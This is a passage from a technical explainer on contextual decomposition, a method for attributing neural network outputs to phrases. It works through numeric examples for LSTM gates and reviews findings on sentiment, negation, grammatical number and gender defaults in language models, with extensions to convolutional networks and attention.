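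| Forget gate | Relevant memory 0.8 | Remaining memory −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase 0.151 | **0.121** | −0.045 |
| Remainder −0.301 | −0.241 | 0.090 |
| Intercept 0.881 | **0.705** | −0.264 |

The input gate and the candidate have three shares each, which makes nine more:

| Input gate | Phrase 0.704 | Remainder −0.260 | Intercept 0.462 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase 0.451 | **0.317** | −0.118 | **0.208** |
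| Remainder 0.098 | 0.069 | −0.025 | 0.045 |
| Intercept 0.269 | **0.189** | −0.070 | 0.124 |

The five cross-terms in bold go to the relevant part and the other ten go to the remainder. Before rounding, the five add up to 1.541 and the ten to −0.435, giving a new memory of 1.106.

Murdoch and colleagues sort the cross-terms by what their factors contain. Any cross-term with a factor from the remainder goes to $\gamma$. A product of two phrase shares goes to $\beta$, and so does a product of a phrase share and an intercept's share. A product of two intercepts owes nothing to the phrase and goes to $\gamma$. If superscripts mark the shares of the phrase ($\beta$), the remainder ($\gamma$) and the intercept ($b$), the rule is

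$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta \odot (g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot g^\beta,$$

$$\gamma^c_t = f^\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f \odot \gamma^c_{t-1} + i^\gamma \odot g + i \odot g^\gamma - i^\gamma \odot g^\gamma + i^b \odot g^b.$$

The second line subtracts $i^\gamma \odot g^\gamma$ because $i^\gamma \odot g$ and $i \odot g^\gamma$ both contain this product, which should count only once.

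The network then applies tanh to the memory, whose two terms are 1.541 and −0.435. The output is 0.802, and the terms' Shapley shares are 1.062 and −0.260. Murdoch and colleagues multiply both shares by the full value of the output gate. If that value is 0.5, the hidden state is 0.401, with a relevant part of 0.531 and a remainder of −0.130.

If this is the last word of the text and the unit has a weight of 4 for some class, the logit for that class is 1.605. The phrase's score is 4 × 0.531 = 2.124, and the remainder's score is −0.519. Murdoch and colleagues plot the difference between a phrase's scores for the two classes in their two-class sentiment models.

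### Words before and after the phrase

The recursion starts with all parts at zero. The relevant part stays at zero until the phrase begins, because a zero term never changes a sum and so gets no share. During the phrase, each word's term counts as relevant. After the phrase, each new word's term counts toward the remainder again.

The relevant part can keep changing after the phrase ends. The forget gate carries over some of the relevant memory, and the relevant part of the hidden state feeds into the next step's gates and candidate. The score of a phrase at the start of a review can therefore rise or fall at every later word, even though the phrase adds no new input.

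In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) changed one line of the released code so that the phrase no longer includes the word at its stop index. They report that this consistently improved the method's results in their experiments.

The sorting rule keeps cross-terms that involve other words out of the relevant part, but those words still influence it in two ways. One is the output gate, which depends on every word so far and multiplies the relevant part as a whole. Murdoch and colleagues left this gate undivided because they found that dividing it did not improve the results.

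The phrase's Shapley share depends on all the terms in a sum, including the remainder's. If the remainder's term in the forget gate were 0 instead of −2, the phrase's share would fall from 0.151 to 0.072. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* reports that the phrase's and remainder's parts added up to the logits with a mean relative error below $10^{-5}$, but notes that changing the words outside the phrase might change the phrase's part.

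### What the Shapley value would do with a product

The Shapley rule applies to a product as easily as to a tanh. Let the two factors be $\beta_1 + \gamma_1$ and $\beta_2 + \gamma_2$. The players are the phrase, which supplies both $\beta$s, and the rest of the text, which supplies both $\gamma$s. The phrase alone gives $\beta_1\beta_2$, the rest alone gives $\gamma_1\gamma_2$, and neither gives 0. By the two-player formula, the phrase gets

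$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_1\beta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\beta_1+\gamma_1)(\beta_2+\gamma_2) - \gamma_1\gamma_2\big] = \beta_1\beta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta_1\gamma_2 + \gamma_1\beta_2\big).$$

The Shapley value therefore gives the phrase half of every cross-term that it shares with the remainder, whereas the 2018 rule gives it none.

For products, then, the original method uses the group-alone rule that Singh and colleagues later chose for ReLU.

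Suppose a gate of 0.8 multiplies content of 3, giving 2.4. The phrase contributes 0.5 of the gate and 2 of the content, and everything else contributes the remaining 0.3 and 1. Under the 2018 rule, the phrase's share of the product is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The Shapley rule adds half of each cross term, 0.5 × 1 and 0.3 × 2, which brings the phrase's share to 1.55.

The two rules differ more if the intercept counts as a third player. The Shapley rule then also splits each product of a phrase's share and an intercept's share equally between the phrase and the intercept, while the 2018 rule gives all of it to the phrase. In the example with 15 cross-terms, 0.705 of the relevant memory comes from the forget gate's intercept multiplied by the phrase's old memory. A Shapley split would give half of that to the intercept.

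The choice depends on what the score is for. Halving the cross-terms treats the phrase and the other words symmetrically, but it credits the phrase with effects that require those other words. If a user wants to know what "good" contributes in "not good", the 2018 rule gives a score for "good" that leaves out its products with "not".

diagNNose includes both conventions. Its general-purpose code applies the Shapley formula to the multiplication itself whenever both factors are already split. If only one factor is split, it multiplies each part by the whole of the other factor, which needs no further rule. diagNNose's *attribute* documentation also lists a variant for generalised contextual decomposition that replaces only the rule for products.

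### When the context only opens or closes a gate

Jumelet and colleagues argue that the 2018 rule discards too much. In their example, a language model has to predict the verb in a sentence such as "The boys near the car greet". The verb's correct form depends only on the subject, "boys", but when the model should use that information depends on the words in between. If those words act by opening a gate, the product of gate and content involves the remainder, and the 2018 rule removes that product from the subject's score.

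They therefore count a cross-term as relevant when the phrase supplies the content and the remainder supplies the gate, and leave it with the remainder when the roles are reversed. They write the relevant kind as $\beta$-$\gamma^*$, and two of the 15 cross-terms belong to it: the remainder's share of the forget gate times the relevant memory, and the remainder's share of the input gate times the phrase's share of the candidate.

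The forget gate in the worked example shows another reason for the change. The gate's value is 0.731, so the network shrinks its old memory by more than a quarter. The 2018 rule multiplies the relevant memory only by the sum of the phrase's and the intercept's shares, which is 1.032, so the relevant memory grows slightly. When the gate has three terms and the intercept comes first, this factor can come close to 1.5, and the rule multiplies by a new factor at every word of a long text. Including the remainder's share restores the gate's true value, and the relevant memory falls from 0.8 to 0.585.

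The drawback is that the score now includes the effect of context. If "not" acts by closing a gate on the content of "good", the generalised rule lowers the score of "good", while the 2018 rule assigns the change to the remainder. The generalised score therefore measures how much of the phrase's content gets through in that sentence.

The idea comes from earlier work on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output score backwards through a network to its inputs. When a gate multiplies a signal, the rule that Arras and colleagues call "signal-take-all" gives the whole score to the signal. They also test a rule that gives each factor half the score, as the Shapley value would if the two factors were the players and an absent factor counted as zero.

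Jumelet and colleagues only partly follow the signal-take-all principle. When the phrase gates content from the candidate's intercept, they credit the cross-term to the phrase, even though the intercept is the signal. In the example, this cross-term is 0.208.

The 2018 version sets the network's initial states to zero, while Jumelet and colleagues start from the states that the model reaches after reading a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which gives better results. They assign these states to the remainder. They also divide the output gate, crediting the phrase with its own share and the intercept's. Their printed formula multiplies these shares by the relevant memory without applying the tanh, so a full decomposition of $h_t$ has to include that step.

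Jumelet and colleagues use a language model with two LSTM layers. The lower layer's hidden state is divided into a relevant part and a remainder, and each is grouped with its counterpart in the upper layer. The output logit consists of the phrase's score, the remainder's score and the last layer's intercept. Jumelet and colleagues often divide the phrase's score by the whole logit to get a relative contribution, which can become very large when the logit is close to zero.

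### Choosing which cross-terms to keep

Once the cross-terms are separate, a user can decide which of them to count as relevant. Jumelet and colleagues define three sets of relevant cross-terms, which the table compares with the 2018 rule. For cross-terms that contain both a gate and content, the label "remainder gates relevant content" refers to the $\beta$-$\gamma^*$ kind.

| Kind of cross-term | Number | 2018 rule | IN | INTERCEPT* | ¬INTERCEPT |
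|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant × relevant | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Relevant × intercept | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Remainder gates relevant content | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Intercept × intercept | 1 | no | only at the phrase's words | yes | no |
| All others | 7 | no | no | no | no |

IN measures what a phrase contributes when the rest of the sentence can gate it. It includes the product of two intercepts only while the network is reading a word of the phrase. Jumelet and colleagues take this rule from Singh and colleagues. In the worked example, IN gives a relevant memory of 1.493, close to the 1.541 of the 2018 rule. The two values are close partly by accident, because the 0.069 and 0.124 that IN adds elsewhere mostly offset the 0.241 it subtracts through the forget gate.

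INTERCEPT* measures what the model would tend to predict from its constants. It assigns all words to the remainder and the initial states to the relevant part. At every step, the product of the two intercepts adds new relevant content, which then passes through the gates as the content of a phrase would. The words still affect the result through the gates, but they add no relevant content. This set can reveal a tendency, such as predicting singular verbs, that exists before any word provides evidence for it.

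¬INTERCEPT leaves out every cross-term that contains an intercept, to measure how much of a phrase's contribution depends on the intercepts. In the example, with the same starting split as before, the relevant memory drops from 1.493 under IN to 0.266.

Part of that drop occurs because ¬INTERCEPT multiplies the relevant memory by the forget gate's value minus the intercept's share, which here is 0.731 − 0.881 = −0.150. The phrase's old memory of 0.8 therefore becomes −0.120, with its sign reversed. If we instead removed the intercept from the network and recomputed the gate, its inputs would sum to −1 and its value would be 0.269, so the memory would shrink but keep its sign. A low score under ¬INTERCEPT shows that the decomposition relies on cross-terms with intercepts, but not what the model would do without its intercepts.

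### The cost of a score

Each phrase requires a separate pass through the text, which according to Singh and colleagues takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. One pass scores the phrase for every class, since the classes differ only in their output weights.

To score each word of a $T$-word text separately, the method makes $T$ passes of $T$ steps each, or $T^2$ steps in total. Arras and colleagues compare this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores all the words in one forward and one backward pass. For a 20-word text, the method takes 400 steps, while layer-wise relevance propagation takes 40. The method needs 210 passes to score every unbroken phrase in that 20-word text.

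For a single phrase, speed is only a minor advantage over the network-level Shapley value, which takes four ordinary runs.

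## What did these scores show about sentiment and grammar in recurrent language models?

Murdoch and colleagues first applied contextual decomposition (CD) to LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. Nobody knows the correct score for a word in such a network, so they compared CD's scores with a simpler model's coefficients and with people's labels for phrases.

Murdoch and colleagues used two collections of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains film reviews of 2 to 52 words, with sentiment labels for each whole review and for the phrases within it. The Yelp collection has 560,000 training reviews of businesses, averaging 160 words. To save computation, they scored only a random sample of Yelp texts of at most 40 words.

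### Word scores and a linear model

Logistic regression gives a word the same coefficient wherever it occurs. Murdoch and colleagues trained a logistic regression on each collection and measured how closely its coefficients correlated with the LSTM's word scores. The table gives these correlations for CD and four other methods, along with results from a test on phrases. Cell decomposition is the earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam.

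| Method | Words, SST | Words, Yelp | Phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

CD ranks first on SST and second on Yelp. A correlation of 0.758 with the linear model's coefficients is good evidence that the scores capture the usual sentiment of words, which a badly broken method would miss, but much weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM. On SST, the LSTM classified 87.2% of reviews correctly and the linear model 83.2%, so the two models must treat some reviews differently, and scores faithful to the LSTM should differ from the coefficients there. A method could also get a perfect correlation by looking up each word's coefficient without using the LSTM.

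Arras and colleagues call this kind of test "not adequate" because the linear model ignores word order and context, which an LSTM can use. They prefer tasks with a known answer. In one, an LSTM with a single hidden unit added two numbers placed somewhere in a sequence, and CD's scores correlated perfectly with those numbers. CD did badly in some subsequent tests, which a later section covers.

### Phrases that disagree with their surroundings

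The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, but "favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile. CD rated "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. The four other methods rated "favorite" neutral or negative in this phrase.

Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp data for similar cases. They used logistic regression on short word sequences to find strongly positive or negative phrases of up to five words that contained a part with the opposite sentiment. CD's scores clearly separated the positive parts from the negative ones, while the other methods gave the two groups nearly identical score distributions.

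A similar test on SST used longer phrases, each of which made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite label to the whole review. The last column of the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for this test, which is 1 if every positive phrase scores above every negative one and 0 if positive phrases show no tendency to score higher. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, and cell decomposition tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones.

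Part of CD's advantage comes from how the other methods score phrases. Integrated gradients, cell decomposition and gradient times input score only single words, so Murdoch and colleagues added up the word scores in each phrase.

The test also favours scores that leave out context. Leave-one-out measures what a word adds to the rest of the text. If the LSTM has learned that "used to be my favorite" is a complaint, removing "favorite" could make the review less negative, and a negative score for the word would then be correct by that measure. CD leaves out the products of a phrase's contributions with those of other words, so it more nearly measures what the phrase would contribute alone. The coefficients and phrase labels also describe phrases without their surroundings. The result therefore shows that an LSTM can preserve a phrase's positive contribution to the end of a negative review,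 but it does not show that the other methods misdescribe the network.

The word and phrase tests rank the methods quite differently. Cell decomposition has the highest word correlation on Yelp but the worst phrase result on SST. Gradient times input has the lowest word correlations but comes second on phrases. A method's agreement with a linear model on single words is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles phrases.

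### Extracting negation

Because CD can score any phrase, it can also measure the effect of combining two parts. Murdoch and colleagues searched SST's training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation, such as "not", "never" or "lacks", followed by something positive or negative. They calculated a negation score by subtracting the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole phrase. For example, if "not" scored −1, "bad" −2 and "not bad" 1, the negation score would be 1 − (−1) − (−2) = 4.

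The negation scores for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting". Both groups lay towards the edges of the distribution of all such combination scores for short phrases. Leave-one-out, the only other method of the five that can produce such a score, found some of the negations, but its two distributions overlapped around zero. Murdoch and colleagues present these results as plots, without an error rate.

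They also averaged the relevant parts of the final hidden state over the data and compared the resulting vectors. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", which suggests that the LSTM represents negated phrases by their combined meaning, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

The subtraction works only if each part's score excludes the other part's effect. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, show that CD fails this condition because its formula for dividing an activation function uses the remainder as well as the relevant part. They propose averaging over many sampled contexts instead.

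Subtracting Shapley shares from the output can hide the terms' joint effect. In the ReLU with terms 3 and −2, the output is 1 and the shares are 2 and −1. These shares already include the joint effect of −2, so subtracting them leaves 1 − 2 − (−1) = 0.

When the LSTM's gates multiply other values, the 2018 rule leaves the cross-terms between "not" and "bad" out of each word's score but includes them in the score for "not bad". Subtracting the two word scores from the phrase score therefore recovers these cross-terms. The negation scores are evidence that the LSTM combines the two words through its gates, but their size depends on how the rule assigns cross-terms.

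### Singular as the default number

Jumelet and colleagues moved from sentiment classifiers to grammar in a language model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They took test sentences from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). In "The boys near the car greet", for example, "car" is an attractor, an intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's. The model is right if it scores the correct verb form higher than the incorrect one.

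Jumelet and colleagues asked how often the correct verb form would still score higher if only part of each form's logit counted. Using the sets of cross-terms from the previous section, they compared the subject's contribution (IN), the intercepts' contribution (INTERCEPT\*), and the subject's contribution without cross-terms that involve an intercept (¬INTERCEPT). They added the output layer's intercept in each case.

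The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The first number in each pair comes from averaging over all orders of the terms, and the second from putting the intercept first.

| Subject and intervening noun | Full model | IN | INTERCEPT\* | ¬INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100 | 73.3 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 69.7 / 7.7 |
| Plural, none | 100 | 100 / 100 | 32.7 / 7.3 | 100 / 65.7 |
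| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 / 91.2 | 99.8 / 100 | 72.7 / 14.8 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 / 91.7 | 98.8 / 100 | 60.5 / 14.3 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0 | 100 / 82.7 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 / 99.8 | 7.0 / 0.5 | 99.8 / 81.0 |

When all orders are used, the intercepts' contribution favours the correct verb for 98.8% of singular subjects with a plural attractor and 0.0% of plural subjects with a singular one, because it almost always favours the singular verb. A plural subject's own contribution is enough to select the plural verb every time. Jumelet and colleagues also measured how much each word contributed to the verb's logit. Plural verbs drew mainly on the plural subject, while singular verbs also drew heavily on words with no grammatical number.

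They conclude that the model uses "default reasoning", predicting a singular verb unless the subject supplies enough evidence for a plural one.

The model defaults to the singular even though the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms in the training text. The output layer's intercept reflects this frequency and is higher on average for plural verbs, so the preference for the singular must come from inside the LSTM layers. The mismatch may be less surprising than it looks because, as Lakretz and colleagues point out, an English plural verb has the same form as the infinitive, so a count of "greet" includes many uses with no plural subject. The relevant frequency for the default is how often each form follows a third-person noun, which the overall count doesn't measure.

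### Masculine as the default gender

Jumelet and colleagues ran a second experiment on pronouns. A sentence that begins "The monk liked the nun, because" can continue with either "he" or "she", so accuracy can't be measured, but CD can show which noun contributed to each pronoun. The researchers built 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns, once with nouns of definite gender, such as "king" and "bride", and once with jobs that people stereotypically associate with men or women.

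Nouns with a definite gender contributed more to the matching pronoun. Stereotypically male jobs such as "doctor" pushed the model towards "he" even more strongly than definitely male nouns did, but stereotypically female jobs such as "nurse" did not push it towards "she". The full model preferred "he" in only 1.2% of sentences with two definitely female nouns, but in 84.6% of sentences with two stereotypically female jobs.

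The intercepts' contribution favoured "he" in every sentence. Part of this comes from the output layer, whose intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". Since the softmax exponentiates the logits, that gap alone multiplies the odds of "he" against "she" by about 5.3. Without the output intercept, the contribution of the LSTM's intercepts still favoured "he" in at least 84.8% of sentences in every condition.

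The default pronoun, "he", occurred nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text, but the default verb form, the singular, was rarer than the plural. Jumelet and colleagues therefore conclude that frequency does not directly determine the default.

### What moving the intercept changed

Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect of the intercept's position only after peer review. They recomputed the results with all orders and published both versions, so readers can check their report that the conclusions still held.

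The main pattern holds in both versions. The intercepts' contribution favours singular verbs, and leaving out cross-terms with intercepts hurts performance on singular sentences more than on plural ones. The direction of the pronoun results is also the same. For example, in sentences with a female subject and a male object, the subject's contribution favours "he" in 29.2% of cases with all orders and in 6.2% with the intercept first. The intercepts' contribution favours "he" in every case in both versions.

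However, the estimate of how much singular agreement depends on the intercepts varies greatly with how we treat order. On singular sentences with no intervening noun, removing the intercept cross-terms lowers the accuracy of the subject's contribution by 3.6 percentage points (from 73.3% to 69.7%) if we average over all orders, but by 92.3 points (from 100% to 7.7%) if the intercept comes first.

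Only the intercept-first numbers fit Jumelet and colleagues' statement that the model has a "strong preference towards plural verbs" without the intercept cross-terms. With all orders, the singular form still scores higher in most sentences with a singular subject, including 60.5% of those with a plural attractor.

That figure understates what a singular subject contributes, because it includes the output layer's intercept, which favours plural verbs. When the intercept is excluded (¬INTERCEPT), the subject's contribution selects the singular verb in 86.3% of the simple sentences and 83.5% of those with a plural attractor. Singular subjects therefore provide evidence for singular verbs, and the singular is not merely a default used when evidence for a plural is missing.

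The intercept-first results for ¬INTERCEPT are also odd. In the simple sentences, they favor the plural verb more often for singular subjects (92.3%) than for plural subjects (65.7%). A possible explanation is the sign reversal in the previous section's worked example, which would turn stored evidence for a singular verb into evidence for a plural one. Averaging over all orders should make such reversals less common, because it often gives the intercept a smaller share of the forget gate. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, but the pattern is a reason not to treat the 7.7% accuracy on singular subjects as a measurement of what the LSTM would do without its intercepts.

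### Evidence from changing the network

Researchers can check the default finding by changing the network and observing what it then predicts. Lakretz and colleagues set the units of the same LSTM to zero one at a time and found two with especially large effects. Without one of them, accuracy for singular subjects with a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Without the other, accuracy for plural subjects with a singular attractor fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. If the singular were only a default, the model would not need a unit to preserve it across a plural noun.

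Zero may not be a neutral value for a unit. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, replaced activations with their averages instead. They did this for the main routes by which the subject and the intervening noun affect the verb. In sentences like "The boys near the car greet", the model was then right for 64–66% of singular subjects and 34–39% of plural ones, so it chose the singular verb about 61–66% of the time. This preference for the singular is far milder than the near-total one in the intercepts' contribution. Lu and colleagues suggest the opposite default, towards the more frequent plural forms, to explain why the effect of plural subjects is less concentrated on the main route.

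Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in three newer models of a different design, the transformers Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a short list of active features. Nearly all the number features they found in the models' word vectors marked plural nouns, and only one marked singular nouns.

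They then swapped a feature's value between matching singular and plural sentences and measured how much this reduced the difference in verb preference. For the main plural feature in Gemma, in sentences like "The man in the park", removing the feature from plural nouns closed 47% of the gap and adding it to singular nouns closed 25%, as we would expect if the singular is the default. In Llama, removing the feature closed 33% and adding it closed 67%, the opposite asymmetry, although Llama's features also mostly marked the plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the asymmetry comes from the language the models learn from rather than how they learn.

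With such a default, a model can get singular and plural sentences right for partly different reasons. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises the related possibility that language models produce verb forms based on specific patterns or surface cues rather than one general rule of agreement.

### How far an LSTM processes words together

Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez, in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, used CD to study how an LSTM combines words. For two words or phrases A and B, they measure

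$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} - (\beta_A + \beta_B) \rVert}{\lVert \beta_{A \cup B} \rVert},$$

where each $\beta$ is the relevant part of the hidden state when that group is the one being scored, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. DI stands for "decompositional interdependence". It is 0 if the contributions of A and B simply add up, and it grows as more of their joint contribution depends on the combination. The numerator is the negation score from earlier, calculated on the hidden state instead of a logit.

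They trained a one-layer LSTM on English Wikipedia text and applied the measure to sentences with known grammatical structure. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one grammatical link away from "questions" and four links away from "the". Words that were closer together in the sentence had higher DI. Among pairs the same number of words apart, DI still broadly fell as the number of grammatical links grew. This trend was clearer for words further apart and did not depend on whether the words were open-class, such as nouns, or closed-class, such as prepositions. Since an LSTM's input is only a sequence of words, this suggests that its gates combine words partly according to grammatical structure.

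Saphra and Lopez then asked how such structure develops in training. They generated a million random symbols and inserted 1,000 pairs of symbols that stand in for "either" and "or". Each pair had an opening and a closing symbol, with a fixed number of symbols between them. In one version of the data, the sequences inside the pairs also appeared often elsewhere, so the LSTM could learn them separately, while in the other they appeared only inside the pairs.

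The LSTM learned to predict the closing symbol faster when the sequences between the opening and closing symbols were familiar, but it then failed on test data with new sequences there. CD scores for the opening symbol alone showed that the model trained on familiar sequences had learned the link to the closing symbol, and had learned it earlier than the other model. Its DI between the opening symbol and the sequence was also higher, and rose during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the LSTM builds long-distance relations on top of shorter sequences it already knows, so it handles those relations poorly when the sequence is new.

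The faster learning has another possible cause, which Saphra and Lopez confirm in their data. Familiar sequences produce smaller prediction errors, so they interfere less with the training signal that links the two symbols. Saphra and Lopez therefore base their argument on DI, which depends on how CD divides credit between a phrase and its interactions. They acknowledge that the influence of outside words on a phrase's relevant part is a crucial source of error for their measure. They also caution that an LSTM can only memorise random sequences, whereas English phrases are predictable because of their structure, so learning may differ on real text.

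## How was the method adapted to convolutional networks and transformers?

The LSTM rules cover weighted sums, tanh, the sigmoid and products. Convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps the largest activation in a neighbourhood. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which rescales whole vectors, and softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. The result of each of these operations depends on all its inputs at once. Researchers extending CD have mostly either run the operation on the relevant part alone and assigned the rest of the output to the remainder, or run it on the full activations and applied the resulting maximum positions, scaling factors or weights to both parts. These two methods can give quite different scores, and neither is the Shapley rule.

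### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer computes weighted sums, using the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The weights $W$ act on each part separately, so only the intercept $b$ needs a rule. Singh and colleagues share it in proportion to the size of the two weighted parts, separately for each unit:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b, \qquad \gamma' = W\gamma + \frac{|W\gamma|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b.$$

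If the weighted parts are 3 and 1 and the intercept is 2, the new parts are 4.5 and 1.5, still in the ratio 3 to 1. The ratio changes when the parts have opposite signs, so 3 and −1 become 4.5 and −0.5.

Because the shares use absolute values, they also depend on how we group the inputs. Suppose three patches contribute 3, −1 and 2 to a unit. If we score each patch separately, the first gets half of the intercept and the second gets a sixth, for a total of two thirds. If we score these two patches as one group, their contributions sum to 2 and the group gets half.

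In a max-pooling layer, Singh and colleagues find the position where the full activation is largest and pass on the relevant part and the remainder from that position. Suppose one position has a relevant part of 5 and a remainder of −3, and its neighbour has 1 and 2. The full activations are 2 and 3, so the layer passes on 1 and 2 from the second position. The 5 is dropped, although the layer would have kept it if the group had been alone. The two-player Shapley formula averages the group's output alone, 5, with the amount the group adds when the remainder is already present, 3 − 2. This gives the group ½[5 + (3 − 2)] = 3 and the remainder 0.

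Dropout layers, which switch off random activations during training, need no such choice, because they multiply both parts by the same factor.

Singh and colleagues first extended the LSTM rules directly, as Godin and colleagues had done independently. On deep ImageNet networks, this produced the noisy and very large scores described earlier, probably because ReLU, unlike the tanh in an LSTM, has no upper limit to keep the Shapley shares small. Parts that cancel each other can therefore grow from layer to layer.

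Singh and colleagues also compared the relevant parts under the revised rules with the activations from running VGG-16 on the chosen patch alone. The two were similar in the early layers but visibly different in the later ones. Some difference is expected because the intercept and pooling rules both use the full activations.

### Layer normalisation and softmax

Kersten and colleagues extended CD to a network with attention, which lets a network draw directly on earlier positions in a text. They chose the SHA-RNN, which combines an LSTM with a single attention layer and a feed-forward layer, so they could compare it with a plain LSTM. Extending CD to this network required two new rules.

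The first is for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector $a$ using the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of its own entries, then applies a learned scale $\alpha$ and a learned intercept $\delta$:

$$\text{LN}(a) = \alpha\,\frac{a - m}{s} + \delta.$$

Kersten and colleagues normalise the relevant part alone and leave the intercept with the remainder:

$$\beta' = \text{LN}(\beta) - \delta, \qquad \gamma' = \text{LN}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{LN}(\beta) + \delta.$$

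This keeps information from the remainder out of $\beta'$, but it also discards the size of $\beta$. For example, with a scale of 1 and an intercept of 0, the vector (3, −1) has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so it normalizes to (1, −1). If the relevant part is (0.1, −0.1), its own standard deviation is 0.1, so it also normalizes to (1, −1). The group is then credited with the whole output, although it supplied only a twentieth of the difference between the two entries. Dividing both parts by the full vector's standard deviation would instead give the group (0.05, −0.05).

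The second rule is for the softmax that turns attention scores into weights:

$$\beta' = \text{softmax}(\beta), \qquad \gamma' = \text{softmax}(\beta + \gamma) - \beta'.$$

Like the sigmoid, softmax does not return 0 for an input of 0. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0 and the group contributed to neither, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, but the group's parts of them are 0.5 and 0.5. The group's parts always add up to 1 and the remainder's to 0. This alone does not add to the group's contribution, because the network multiplies the weights by other vectors, to which the group may have contributed nothing.

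### A test on subjects and verbs

To check whether the scores made sense, Kersten and colleagues trained an SHA-RNN and an LSTM on English Wikipedia text and another pair on Dutch. They then compared the subject's scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb. In "The boys at the car greet", the plural subject "boys" should contribute more to "greet" than to "greets".

The table gives results for sentences of this type in which the intervening noun differs in number from the subject. "Verb" is the percentage of sentences where the model scored the correct verb form higher than the incorrect one, and "subject" is the percentage where the subject's score was higher for the correct form.

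| Model | Singular subject: verb | Singular subject: subject | Plural subject: verb | Plural subject: subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English SHA-RNN | 83.8 | 93.5 | 82.5 | 8.8 |
| English LSTM | 54.8 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 54.6 |
| Dutch SHA-RNN | 95.2 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 20.7 |
| Dutch LSTM | 94.7 | 48.3 | 98.5 | 70.0 |

The English SHA-RNN usually chose the correct verb for plural subjects, but the subject's CD score favoured that verb in only 2.3% to 15.7% of cases across all ten types of sentence with a plural subject. For the Dutch SHA-RNN, the subject's score favoured the correct verb more often in longer sentences, in up to 66.2% of cases. By contrast, in one type of English sentence, the LSTM chose the correct singular verb only 43.7% of the time, although the subject's score favoured it in 94.0% of cases.

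Kersten and colleagues compare the plural result to the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found, but they point out that their models' accuracy shows no similar bias, and they leave the cause open. The comparison also fits poorly because the plural subject in their models appears to favour the singular verb. In the earlier LSTM, the default came from the intercepts, and the plural subject's contribution, together with the output intercept, selected the plural verb every time.

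In the English SHA-RNN, the subject's score favours the singular verb in 93.5% of sentences with a singular subject and about 91% of those with a plural one. The score therefore barely depends on the subject's number, and probably includes a preference for the singular verb that has little to do with the subject. This preference may come from the products of the subject's contribution and the intercepts, or from CD's layer-normalisation rule, which enlarges a small relevant part. Comparing how strongly singular and plural subjects favour each verb would remove any constant preference. Kersten and colleagues suggest checking the scores against SHAP and integrated gradients.

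### Dividing an attention head

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer usually contains several attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. For the position it is updating, a head computes a query vector $q$. For every position $i$ that it can draw on, it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head's output $z$ is a weighted sum of the values:

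$$z = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \frac{q \cdot k_2}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, extend CD to this calculation and call the result CD-T. Queries, keys and values are weighted sums, so Singh and colleagues' shared-intercept rule divides them. After that, CD-T repeats the head's calculation with relevant parts only:

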